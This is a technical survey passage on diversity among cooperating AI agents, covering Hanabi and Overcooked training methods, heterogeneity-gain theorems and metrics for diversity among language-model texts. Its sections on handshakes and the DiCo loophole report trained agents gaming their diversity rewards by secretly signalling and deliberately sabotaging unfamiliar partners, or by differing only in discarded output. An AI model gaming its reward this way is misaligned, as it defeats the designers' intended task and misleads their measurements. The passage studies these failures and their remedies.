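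Agents that train only with copies of themselves, a method called self-play, invent conventions that other agents don't know. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites an experiment in which separately trained agents scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves but only 0 to 5 with one another. The score of such a mixed team is called its cross-play score.

Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a population of agents together with another agent that learned to play well with all of them. They also rewarded the population for diversity, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' trajectories. This divergence is 0 if all the agents produce the same trajectories with the same frequencies, and it is highest if no two agents ever produce the same trajectory. When the agents are weighted equally,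 it equals the mutual information between a trajectory and the identity of the agent that produced it. The diversity reward was therefore nearly the same kind of bonus that Li and colleagues gave their agents.

In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues started from a training method that already discouraged arbitrary conventions. Separately trained agents averaged 23.65 points when paired with each other, which is called cross-play. Training an agent on a population without the diversity reward left the score at 23.66, and adding the reward raised it to 24.09. That 0.43-point gain closed most of the gap between cross-play and the score of about 24.2 that these agents reached when playing with themselves. The cross-play partners were all trained by the same method, so this was an easier test than playing with people.

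*Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) compared trajectory diversity with a measure based on action probabilities, within one training method, and found similar performance. The researchers suspected that the diversity term had minimal effect. Since they only swapped one measure for the other, the comparison cannot show whether both helped equally or neither helped.

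### Rewarding pairs for failing with outsiders

Trajectories can differ even when the strategy is the same. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, gave an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. Two pairs of cooks can divide the work in the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. A measure based on trajectories or actions counts the pairs as different, even though a cook from one could join the other without trouble.

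This suggests measuring diversity by incompatibility. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, trained agents to do well with their own partners and badly with other members of the population. In its simplest form, the reward is

(score with own partner) − α × (score with an outsider)

If two pairs differ only in their routes, swapping partners between them does not lower the score, so the agents get no reward for that difference. Charakorn and colleagues proved that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Their method found more solutions than earlier methods in games with several possible goals. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, agents that practiced with the resulting partners became more robust.

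Sarkar and colleagues demonstrated the advantage in a small game where two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many combinations of choices lead to a reward S and are compatible with each other, while only one leads to a reward G, and it is incompatible with the rest. A bonus for different actions typically produced several ways of reaching S. With the incompatibility reward at α = 1, a second pair that reached S would gain nothing after the subtraction, so it learned to reach G instead.

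### How agents learned to sabotage

Incompatible policies cannot be similar, but they can use the same strategy and deliberately fail when paired with each other. Suppose two pairs play Overcooked in the same way and score 20 points in any combination. With α = 0.5, each pair's reward is 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 10. Now one pair keeps cooking the same way but adds a secret signal at the start of the game, which loses it a point, and its members stop working if a partner doesn't respond. The pair scores 19 with itself and 0 with outsiders, so its reward rises to 19.

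Sarkar and colleagues called such signals handshakes. In one of their examples, a cook puts a plate in a strange place. If the partner picks it up, they cooperate, and if not, the cook sabotages the game. This strategy barely lowers a pair's score in self-play, because the partners always respond to the signal and so never reach the situations in which they would sabotage each other.

In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found the same problem on a larger scale. They trained new agents to differ from each of four existing Hanabi agents, which served as targets. In about a quarter of the games, the new agent played with its target and received the reward with its sign reversed. The resulting agents scored almost 24 points when paired with themselves and about 0 with their targets, which looks like nearly perfect diversity.

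To check for sabotage, Cui and colleagues counted how often agents played cards that they knew from hints to be unplayable. The new agents did this on average between 1.14 and 2.36 times per game with the agents they had trained against, and 1.57 times with agents they had not. Almost every unfamiliar agent scored close to 0 with them. They had learned to recognize unfamiliar partners and lose on purpose. Such partners are poor practice for cooperation, because no sensible stranger plays that way.

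### Two ways to discourage sabotage

Both groups tried to prevent agents from inferring whether the reward was reversed. Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, adds "mixed-play" games. For a random number of steps, the software chooses each player's moves from a mixture of the new pair and an outsider. From then on, the new pair plays normally and earns the ordinary reward. The agents may therefore find themselves in a situation that an outsider helped to create and still have to do well from there. A missed signal no longer proves that sabotage will pay off. Training minimizes

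−J(self) + αJ(cross) − βJ(mixed)

where each J is an average score and β is the weight of mixed-play. The cross-play term uses whichever earlier pair is most compatible with the new one.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game where two players on a line of five positions score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Agents from the first pair they trained scored a perfect 2.0 together but only 0.384 with a scripted partner that preferred to go left, so a useful second pair would work well with that partner.

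| Weight of mixed-play (β) | Score with itself | Score with first pair | Mixed games with a step off the line | Score with left-leaning partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second pair was the least compatible with the first, and therefore the most diverse by this measure, but this was partly because it stepped off the line. At β = 0.5, it was slightly more compatible, never stepped off the line, and worked best with the left-leaning partner. At β = 1, the mixed-play term was too strong, and the second pair followed the same path as the first in 24% of mixed games.

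CoMeDi also worked with human partners. Sarkar and colleagues trained an Overcooked agent on eight conventions and had 25 people play with it. The average score was 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained on incompatible partners without mixed-play, 2.24 for one trained on partners with different action probabilities, and 2.08 for one trained by self-play. People who played with an expert human averaged 3.25. This is good evidence that the method helped, but much of the variety went unused. Of the situations that matched a particular convention, half matched the one from ordinary self-play, and three of the eight conventions matched almost none.

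Cui and colleagues' method, ADVERSITY, uses Hanabi's hidden cards. At each turn, the software generates a game consistent with everything the learning agent has seen. With probability λ, it assumes that the target agent made all the earlier moves, lets the target make the next one, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, the agent's partner is a copy of itself and the reward keeps its normal sign. The same history can therefore lead to either kind of reward, so recognizing the partner's past behavior doesn't help the agent. λ falls from 0.25 to 0 over the stages of training so that the final agents concentrate on playing well.

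These agents scored between 23.9 and 24.2 with themselves and between 1.9 and 9.1 with their targets. They played known unplayable cards at most 0.10 times per game, about as often as ordinary agents do through mistakes or risky bets. Measured by cross-play alone, they were less diverse than the saboteurs, but their differences made sense as strategy. For example, one target used number hints to point out playable cards, but the agents trained against it consistently used color hints. Cui and colleagues noted that the method needs a lot of computing power. They tested the quality of the partners, but not whether practicing with them improved another agent. The method also cannot be used in games like Overcooked, where both players see everything and there are no hidden cards to reinterpret.

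*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that neither remedy solves the problem completely. In its example game, each player makes a single choice. A pair can raise its diversity reward by picking an option that is slightly worse for itself but far worse for outsiders. Making outsiders harder to recognize does not help, because the pair never needs to recognize anyone. The paper proposes letting a pair become less compatible with others only when doing so improves its own score.

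Even sensible differences among training partners do not guarantee better cooperation. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used algorithms that search for good but varied solutions to create the most behaviorally diverse population of Overcooked partners in their comparison. Agents trained with this population cooperated worse with partners they hadn't trained with. None of the several diversity measures the researchers tried was a good indicator of how well the trained agent would cooperate.

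### PopGen: describing the differences first

Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, agree that distances between trajectories can miss the differences that matter for coordination. Their method starts from descriptions in ordinary language. A language model reads about a game and proposes many styles of play, such as a cook who specializes in bringing onions to the pot. It then selects the best candidates. To measure the variety of the set, Teiletche and colleagues convert each description into an embedding and average the distance between every two:

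distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

Identical embeddings have a distance of 0, and embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a distance of 1. PopGen uses this distance to evaluate a population, not to reward the partners during training, so the partners can't gain a bonus through sabotage.

Next, a language model writes a short program that plays in the described style. Another model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and if it doesn't, the program is revised further. A separate agent then practices with the finished programs, more often with the ones it handles badly.

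Teiletche and colleagues tested these agents in four games with scripted partners absent from training. PopGen's agents had the highest average score in every game, but in two of the games, including Overcooked, their results overlapped with CoMeDi's across repeated runs. With the most difficult partner in Overcooked, PopGen's agents averaged 31.2 points while CoMeDi's averaged 11.2. The standard deviation across PopGen's five runs was 44.6, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

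The way agents divided the work in Overcooked makes it clearer why variety helped. Partners from ordinary self-play mostly fetched onions, so the agents that practiced with them never learned to put onions in the pot and got stuck when a new partner left that job to them. Agents trained with PopGen did each of the four main jobs between 21% and 27% of the time and switched roles depending on what their partner did.

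More styles of play also made the agents more reliable. With only one or two styles in the practice population, every agent failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the worst results improved sharply, while the average improved little after four. This supports practicing with several kinds of partner, but it does not show that embedding distance is the right way to choose them, because adding styles increased both the distance and the number of jobs the partners covered.

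Descriptions also introduce a new problem, because a program may not behave as described. Across the four games, the programs matched their descriptions in an average of about 66% of the judged games, compared with 43% when a language model wrote a reward function and a neural network learned from it. Partners with varied descriptions can therefore still play more alike than described.

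## 2023 to 2025: when a team task repays difference

Much of the research on varied teammates assumed that variety would help and tested its methods in games that needed it. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge asked which team tasks reward difference. They began with a measure of how differently agents act, then found a way to set the degree of difference directly, and finally developed a theory of when difference helps a team.

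### Measuring difference between policies

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare two agents by giving both the same observation and measuring how far apart their responses are. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the probability in one agent's range of possible actions to turn it into the other's. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average of this distance:

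SND = average of W(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o)) over all pairs of agents i and j and all observations o

Here πᵢ(o) is agent i's range of actions after observation o, and the observations come from the team's attempts at the task. Unlike an identity-based reward, SND counts robots in different corners as different only if they would act differently after the same observation.

Adding a third agent that is as far from the first two as they are from each other leaves SND unchanged, but adding a copy of an existing agent lowers it. If four agents form two matching pairs, only four of the six pairings differ, so SND is two thirds of the distance between the two behaviors. When Bettini and colleagues trained simulated robots to go to two goals, SND was 1.49 with one robot per goal and 0.98 with two per goal, a ratio of 0.66, close to the predicted two thirds.

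They also trained four robots with four, three, two or one goals among them. The robots earned the same reward in every case, but SND fell as more of them shared a goal, reaching about 0 when they all did. A high SND therefore doesn't mean a team is better. But diversity can still help when it doesn't raise the reward in training. In another test, two robots joined by an unevenly loaded bar had to pass through a gap. They earned the maximum reward whether they shared one network or had separate ones. The robots with separate networks, which had learned to behave differently from each other, coped better when the researchers later added noise to the observations.

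### Setting the amount of diversity directly

A diversity bonus changes what the agents are trying to achieve, and its designer cannot know in advance how much diversity it will produce. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called DiCo (Diversity Control) that builds the desired amount into the policies. Each agent's output is the sum of a part that all the agents share and a rescaled part of its own:

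πᵢ(o) = shared part + (target SND / current SND) × individual part i

The current SND is the SND of the individual parts before rescaling. Suppose two robots' individual parts push with forces of +1 and −1, which are 2 apart, and the target is 0.5. DiCo multiplies both by 0.25, so one robot pushes 0.25 above the shared force and the other 0.25 below it. Subtracting one policy from the other cancels the shared part, so the distance between them grows in proportion to the multiplier. The team therefore always has the target SND. In practice, the software estimates the current SND from recent training data.

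DiCo fixes only the average difference between agents, so they can learn where to differ. When two robots had different goals, they differed most in the area between the goals, where they had to move in opposite directions. In a game of tag, two chasers with separate networks and no constraint reached an SND of about 0.3, and both just ran after the evader. Setting the target to 0.6 nearly doubled their reward. For example, one chaser might follow the evader around an obstacle while the other cut off its escape.

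Bettini and colleagues then gave both robots the same goal, which made acting alike the best policy. The reward fell as the diversity target rose, and at a target of 1 only one robot reached the goal. At lower targets, the robots met the requirement by acting differently far from the goal, where this did the least harm. Four robots pushing a box from the inside learned fastest with a target of 0 or 0.1. Even robots with different goals failed to learn a stable policy at a target of 1.5, because they could no longer act alike where they needed to.

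The constraint had a loophole too. The simulator reduces any output above a robot's maximum force to that maximum, so agents could meet the diversity target by differing only in the part it discarded. Bettini and colleagues added a penalty for outputs beyond the limit to discourage this, although DiCo was designed to avoid extra rewards. The designer must also choose the target, which requires knowing, or finding out by trial, how much diversity the task needs.

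### A model of divided effort

Michael Amir, Bettini and Prorok studied that question mathematically in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* In their model, each of N agents has one unit of effort to divide among M tasks. The entry rᵢⱼ of the effort matrix is the effort that agent i puts into task j, which cannot be negative.

An inner aggregator T turns each column into a score for that task, and an outer aggregator U combines the task scores into the team's reward:

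R = U(T₁(column 1), …, T_M(column M))

An aggregator can be a sum, an average, a maximum or a minimum, among other things. It must treat its inputs interchangeably, and a larger input must never lower its output. The heterogeneity gain is then

ΔR = (best reward when agents may divide their effort differently) − (best reward when all agents must divide it identically)

In theory the gain is never negative, because agents that may differ can also choose to be the same.

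Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two goals. Each goal's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If both agents put c into the first goal and 1 − c into the second, the goals score c and 1 − c, so the reward is at most 1/2, which the agents reach by splitting their effort evenly. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a different goal, both goals score 1 and the reward is 1, which is 1/2 more than the agents can earn by acting identically.

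Now let each goal's score be the average effort of the two agents. Specialists give each goal an average of (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and so do identical agents that split their effort evenly, so the gain is 0. But if every agent has to choose a single goal, identical agents put no effort into one goal and the team scores 0, while specialists still score 1/2. The table gives the gain for these and the other combinations of minimum, average and maximum.

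| Score of each goal | Team's reward | Gain if agents can split effort | Gain if each agent picks one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-placed agent | Worst goal | 1/2 | 1 |
| Best-placed agent | Average of goals | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best-placed agent | Best goal | 0 | 0 |
| Average of agents | Worst goal | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average of agents | Average of goals or best goal | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-placed agent | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |

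### When uneven effort pays

For other aggregators, the answer depends on whether they favor uneven inputs. An aggregator is Schur-convex if making its inputs more unequal, while keeping their total the same, never lowers the result, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises it. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, because efforts of 1 and 0 give 1 while efforts of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, because the same pairs of efforts give 1 and about 1.41. A plain sum doesn't change, so it is both. "Strictly" means that the result changes whenever the inequality does.

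Amir and colleagues proved three theorems for teams of at least two agents with at least two tasks, when agents can split their effort freely. By Theorem 3.1, the gain is positive if every inner aggregator is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises whenever any task score rises. The exception is when identical agents can do their best only by putting all their effort into one task. The proof keeps the total effort on each task but redistributes it among the agents. For example, if two identical agents each split their effort evenly between two tasks, each task receives one unit. Assigning one agent to each task keeps those totals but divides the effort on each task less evenly between the agents, so both scores rise. If the inner aggregator is the sum of squares, each score rises from 0.5 to 1.

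Theorem 3.1 does not cover the 1/2-versus-1 example, because the team's reward there is its lowest goal score, and raising only the higher score does not increase that reward. The example relies on direct calculation instead.

By Theorem 3.2, the gain is zero if every inner aggregator is Schur-concave. Giving every agent in any specialized team the team's average division of effort keeps each task's total effort the same and spreads it more evenly across agents, so no score falls. A plain sum is Schur-concave, so specialists give no advantage on a task that depends only on total effort if agents can split their effort.

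A strictly Schur-convex outer aggregator gives a higher reward for one very high task score than for several moderate ones with the same total, and identical agents can produce that high score by all working on the same task. Theorem 3.3 shows that the gain is then zero, provided that task scores are never negative, a task without effort scores nothing, and the scores always add up to the same total. Without the last condition, the gain can be positive. Suppose each goal's score is that of its best-placed agent and the team's reward is the sum of the squared scores, which is strictly Schur-convex. Two specialists get a reward of 1² + 1² = 2, while identical agents get at most 1, because specializing raises the total of the scores from 1 to 2.

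Two well-known games illustrate the difference. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several colonels distribute troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the team's total on each battlefield matters, so the colonels gain nothing by using different plans. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food by standing on it. If one agent is enough to collect an item, agents that spread out can collect several items at a time, while a group that always moves together collects only one.

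### Do trained agents follow the theory?

The theorems compare the best possible teams, but trained agents may fall short of them. Amir and colleagues therefore trained teams with one shared network and teams with separate networks and compared their rewards. In a one-step game where four agents each had to pick one of four tasks, the gains matched the theory exactly. The gain was 1 when each task's score came from its best agent and the team's reward came from its lowest-scoring task. When agents could split their effort across tasks, the same rule produced a gain of 0.69, compared with a predicted 0.75.

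Separate networks could also hurt performance. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, the team earned a reward only if all eight agents picked the same task. The predicted gain was 0, but the measured gain averaged −0.75 because the separate networks took longer to settle on a common choice.

In multi-goal capture, robots had to move toward two goals, and each robot's effort toward a goal depended on its distance from both. Separate networks gained 0.21 when each goal counted its closest robot and the team was paid for its worst goal, and 0.12 when it was paid for the average of the goals. No other rule produced a clear gain. Robots that shared a network headed for the midpoint between the goals. Robots with separate networks each took a goal, but they swung wide of the direct route. The formula for effort explains why: with two goals, it is

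effort toward goal 1 = (distance to goal 2) / (distance to goal 1 + distance to goal 2)

A robot can therefore raise its effort toward one goal by moving away from the other, so the task reward itself encouraged some needless difference among the robots.

In tag with two chasers and two evaders, the gain was 3.47 when the team's reward depended on the less-caught evader and one chaser was enough to catch it. The gain was 1.68 when catching depended on the average of the chasers' efforts. The theory also predicted a gain when the reward was averaged over the evaders, but the measured gain of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across runs, is too uncertain to support that prediction.

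In the football test, only part of the reward fit the theory. Two agents earned the usual reward for moving the ball toward the goal, plus a reward for covering both the ball and a defender. When one agent was enough to cover each target, separate networks gained 1.76 if the team was rewarded for the less-covered target and 1.18 if it was rewarded for the average of the two. They gained almost nothing (0.01) when both agents' coverage was averaged. The game was the same in all three cases, so it did not alone determine whether differences between the agents helped.

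### Searching for rewards that favor specialists

The same researchers built an algorithm to look for such rewards automatically. HetGPS (Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search) trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same simulated environment. It then adjusts the environment's settings, θ, to widen the gap between them:

θ ← θ + α × gradient of (reward with separate networks − reward with a shared network)

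where α is the size of each step. The simulator is differentiable, which means the software can calculate how a small change in θ would alter the rewards. Reversing the sign makes the algorithm look for tasks that identical agents can do equally well.

In multi-goal capture, Amir and colleagues used HetGPS to adjust how heavily each aggregator weighted its larger inputs. It moved the inner aggregator toward the maximum and the outer one toward the minimum, as the theory predicted. The same happened when they started it at the opposite extreme, but they tried that only three times and have no proof that the search always converges. Because HetGPS changes the task until agents that differ earn more reward than identical ones, it is better suited to building test cases than to deciding whether agents on an existing task should differ.

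In a further experiment, Amir and colleagues gave the robots a sensor that detected nearby teammates. As the sensor's range increased, the advantage of having separate networks shrank until it disappeared. The robots still had to go to different goals, but those with a shared network could now detect each other and split up. SND would not detect this division of labor, because robots that share a network respond identically to the same observation.

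### Tasks that agents can do in parallel

Rewards are not the only reason to specialize. A narrow kitchen may leave no room for two cooks at the stove, whatever the team's reward, and Amir and colleagues leave the role of such physical constraints as an open question. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, had studied it in the cooking game Overcooked. They estimate how much faster two cooks would be than one if each made whole soups independently:

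speed-up = 1 / (sum of f/s over all the steps)

where f is a step's share of the work and s is 2 if both cooks can do the step at once and 1 if they can't. If half the work needs the only pot, the speed-up is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33. A second pot raises it to 2. The lower the speed-up, the more the cooks should benefit from dividing the steps between them.

Across 3,200 kitchens, trained pairs did specialize more where the predicted speed-up was lower (a correlation of −0.49). In a smaller test that kept kitchen size constant, the correlation was −0.67. But pairs in larger kitchens tended to specialize even when two generalists would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a narrow role is easier to learn when there is more to explore. So even when agents specialize without a bonus, that doesn't prove specialization helps them do the task.

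### What this implies for a diversity bonus

The two-goal model makes it possible to calculate what a bonus would do. (These calculations are not from the papers.) Suppose the agents have to work together, so that each goal counts its worst-placed agent and the team is paid for its best goal. Two agents that both choose the first goal earn 1. If one of them shifts a share d of its effort to the second goal, the team earns 1 − d. With a bonus of λd, the total is

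1 − d + λd = 1 − (1 − λ)d

The agents do best by staying together when λ is below 1, but above 1 they do best by separating completely, and the team's real reward falls to zero. Many tasks have no range of λ in which the bonus is harmless. If a difference of d lowers the team's real reward by d², the agents maximize λd − d² by choosing d = λ/2, so any positive λ lowers the team's real reward by λ²/4.

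If each goal's score is the agents' average effort on it, and the team's reward is its lowest goal score, then specialists and agents that split their effort evenly both get a reward of 1/2. A diversity bonus then favors specialists, which raises the diversity score to its maximum without changing the team's task reward.

A bonus can help when the task rewards difference but the agents have trouble discovering it. In the earlier case, each goal counts only its best-placed agent, and the team's reward is its lowest goal score. If both agents start by splitting their effort evenly and only one shifts some effort to the first goal, that goal's score rises, but the second still scores 1/2, so the team's reward stays the same. The reward rises only when the other agent shifts effort to the second goal. A bonus starts this process by rewarding the first agent's shift. Once both have specialized,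 the task reward is enough to keep them there, which supports Jiang and Lu's choice to reduce their bonus to zero during training.

### From divided effort to language models

The theory does not transfer easily to a team of language models. It needs at least two tasks and a fixed amount of effort to divide between them. But agents that vote on a mathematics problem all have the same task, and two half-finished proofs can't simply be added together to make a complete one. The theory also assumes that more effort never lowers a score, whereas an agent that argues harder for a wrong answer may persuade the others. Finally, it treats agents as equally capable, but the models in a mixed team usually aren't.

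Copies of a language model can also differ by chance. In the theory, identical agents that must each pick one goal always pick the same one. But two copies that choose at random between two goals will pick different ones half the time. If each goal needs only one agent and the team's reward is its score on its worst goal, the average reward is 1/2 instead of the 0 predicted by the theory. Random sampling alone therefore produces half of the gain that the theory attributes to having different agents.

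The nearest counterpart to an inner aggregator is the step that turns several answers into one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, model the quality of the final answer as

Q = s × (quality of the best answer) + (1 − s) × (average quality)

where s is 1 if the team always selects its best answer and 0 if it picks at random. A mixed team beats copies of the best model only if s exceeds

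s* = (best model's quality − mixed team's average) / (mixed team's best answer − mixed team's average)

If the best model scores 7, the mixed team averages 6 and its best answer typically scores 9, then s* is 1/3. In the paper's test on 42 tasks, a mixed team won 81% of comparisons with a single model when a judge selected the answer, 50% with a majority vote, and 18% when another model blended the answers. With judges that had not helped select the answers, the estimates shrank by 53% to 67%, but the direction of the results held. The formula also assumes that copies of one model give equally good answers, which fits mathematics poorly because repeated answers from one model are often a mixture of right and wrong.

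Yang and colleagues explain that variety is valuable because it adds evidence, rather than because it divides the work. In their model, a team recovers at least 1 − e^(−αK) of the missing information about the answer, where αK is the effective evidence the agents supply. Raising αK from 1 to 2 increases this minimum from 63% to 86%, and mixing models helps if it raises αK. Under this model, two agents that reach the same answer from separate evidence would be useful, even though a reward for different answers would give them nothing.

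Neither account includes the difficulty of coordinating. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six teams of mixed models scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models teamed with copies of themselves, though the mixed teams typically did better on the basic tasks. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that diversity had no universal effect on the performance of language-model teams, and that trends depended on the task and varied widely.

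## Measuring difference between agents' texts and beliefs

The difference between two robots is a difference in forces or movements, but language-model agents act by writing, and two texts can differ in their words, meaning, method or conclusion. Researchers have introduced many scores to measure these differences but have not named them consistently. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys 21 scores that use embeddings and finds, for example, that one paper defines "Remote-Clique" as the sum of the distances between texts and another defines it as the mean of those distances. Comparing the scores' formulas is therefore safer than comparing their names.

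### Counting shared words

The oldest of these scores count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Distinct-n, in use since 2016, is

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Suppose one agent writes "there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds" and another writes "there are 280 emeralds and 140 rubies". Each sentence contains six two-word sequences, and three of them appear in both, so distinct-2 is 9/12 = 0.75. A related score for pairs of texts, the n-gram distance, is 1 minus the fraction of distinct sequences that appear in both texts. Here it is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67. A third agent writes "there are 140 rubies and 70 emeralds", which contradicts the first. But these two sentences share four sequences, so their distance is only 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, which is less than the distance between the first sentence and its restatement.

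Self-BLEU dates from 2018. BLEU is a score for machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also appear in reference texts, with a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU uses the other agents' texts as the references:

Self-BLEU = average of BLEU(text i, all the other texts)

Diversity is then 1 − Self-BLEU. A larger team gives each text more references to match, so Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of agents even if the way they write doesn't change.

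One measure of diversity in a set of mathematical solutions is the share of their equations that are unique. But this measure counts y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 as different equations, even though rewriting one as the other doesn't change the method.

Counting words takes little compute and detects copying well, but word counts can rise while the range of meanings shrinks. Kong and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0 to 2. The vocabulary of one model, Phi-4, grew about 36-fold, while the distance in meaning between its separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

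### Averaging the distances between embeddings

To compare meanings, researchers pass each text through an encoder, a model that turns texts into embeddings, and then calculate

mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of texts

In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026), Patel gave three copies of one model different roles and 100 grade-school mathematics questions, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.888. If every pair among three texts had that similarity, their mean pairwise distance would be 0.112.

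The mean distance between texts does not show how they are arranged. One team's four texts could form two pairs of duplicates, with a cosine of 0 between the pairs, while another team's four texts could all differ, with a cosine of 1/3 between any two. Both teams have a mean distance of 0.67, although the first has produced two different texts and the second has produced four.

Su and colleagues tested the scores on sets of 10,000 items that varied in one respect at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were from one another. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance was much less reliable than several alternatives at ranking the sets correctly, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No score responded to only one of the three properties. But their sets were far larger than any team of agents, so the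 scores may compare differently on groups of three or four texts.

### The determinant of the similarity matrix

The cosines can be arranged in a similarity matrix K, with one row and one column for each text and 1s along the diagonal. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the determinant of K is the square of the volume that the embeddings span. For n texts with the same cosine c in every pair, it is

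det K = (1 + (n − 1)c) × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

For the three texts, this is 2.776 × 0.112² ≈ 0.035. The value would be 1 if the texts were unrelated (cosines of 0) and 0 if they were identical.

The determinant distinguishes the two groups of four texts: it is 0 for the two pairs of duplicates and about 0.59 for the four different texts. But a single pair of duplicates makes it 0, so nine different texts and a copy of one of them score the same as ten copies of one text. The determinant also depends on the size of the group. Any two of the three texts have a determinant of 0.21, and adding the third lowers it to 0.035, although the third text is no more redundant than the others.

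Training methods that use the determinant usually take its logarithm, which is undefined at 0, so they add a small number ε to the diagonal:

log det(K + εI)

where I is the matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With ε at one millionth, three identical texts score −26.5, the three texts at 0.888 score −3.4, and three unrelated texts score 0. An agent therefore gains far more by no longer producing exact copies than by making similar texts truly different.

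### Two "effective numbers" of agents

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which equals the actual number when all species are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. The Vendi Score replaces the species' shares of the population with the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, which measure how much of the collection lies along each independent direction. The eigenvalues of K add up to n, so dividing them by n gives shares λᵢ that add up to 1, and

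Vendi Score = exp(−sum of λᵢ log λᵢ)

In the running example, the eigenvalues are 2.776, 0.112 and 0.112, and the shares are about 0.925, 0.037 and 0.037. The Vendi Score is 1.37, so the three texts are about as diverse as 1.37 completely different ones. The score also distinguishes the two groups of four texts. It is 2 for the pairs of duplicates and 3.46 for the four different texts. If the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of text in a large collection doubles from two to four to eight, the Vendi Score doubles each time, but the mean distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875.

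*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) describes a family of scores, including the Vendi Score, that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. One that gives rare items less weight than the Vendi Score does is 1 divided by the sum of λᵢ², which equals 1.16 for the three texts.

Effective rank is a similar measure with a longer history in signal processing. To calculate it, Patel made each text's embedding a row of a matrix E and found the singular values σᵢ of E. The formula is

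effective rank = exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all the singular values)

If the embeddings have length 1, the singular values of E are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. For the three texts, the singular values are 1.666, 0.335 and 0.335, and their shares of the total are 0.713, 0.143 and 0.143. Taking square roots gives the small directions more weight, which raises the effective rank to 2.22. Patel's measured average was 2.17.

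| Score | Three identical texts | Every cosine 0.888 | Every cosine 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0 | 0.112 | 1 |
| Determinant of K | 0 | 0.035 | 1 |
| Vendi Score (eigenvalues of K) | 1 | 1.37 | 3 |
| Effective rank (singular values of E) | 1 | 2.22 | 3 |

The same three texts therefore count as either 1.4 or 2.2 effective agents. The names are also confusing. As Friedman and Dieng point out, the Vendi Score is itself an effective rank, but it is the effective rank of K, whereas Patel uses that of E. Yang and colleagues could not observe the number of independent sources of evidence in their model of teams, so they estimated it with a score they call K\*. They describe K\* as an "entropy effective rank", but they calculate it from the eigenvalues of K, so it is the Vendi Score. Their teams' K\* ranged from 1.20 to 1.52 on a test of science questions. These values are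 not directly comparable with Patel's much higher 2.17, because the two formulas would give different results even on identical data.

Neither number is a count of independent votes. Three agents can write almost the same solution and make arithmetic mistakes on different questions, or write very different solutions that rest on the same false assumption. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating K\* separately for agents with right answers and agents with wrong ones. The most accurate teams usually had more diversity among the agents with right answers than among those with wrong ones.

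Some of that pattern may come from group size, because the Vendi Score rises with the number of texts even when their pairwise similarity stays the same. If eight of ten agents are right, and every pair of texts within each group has a cosine similarity of 0.888, the Vendi Score is 1.67 for the eight right answers and 1.24 for the two wrong ones.

### Sorting texts into groups

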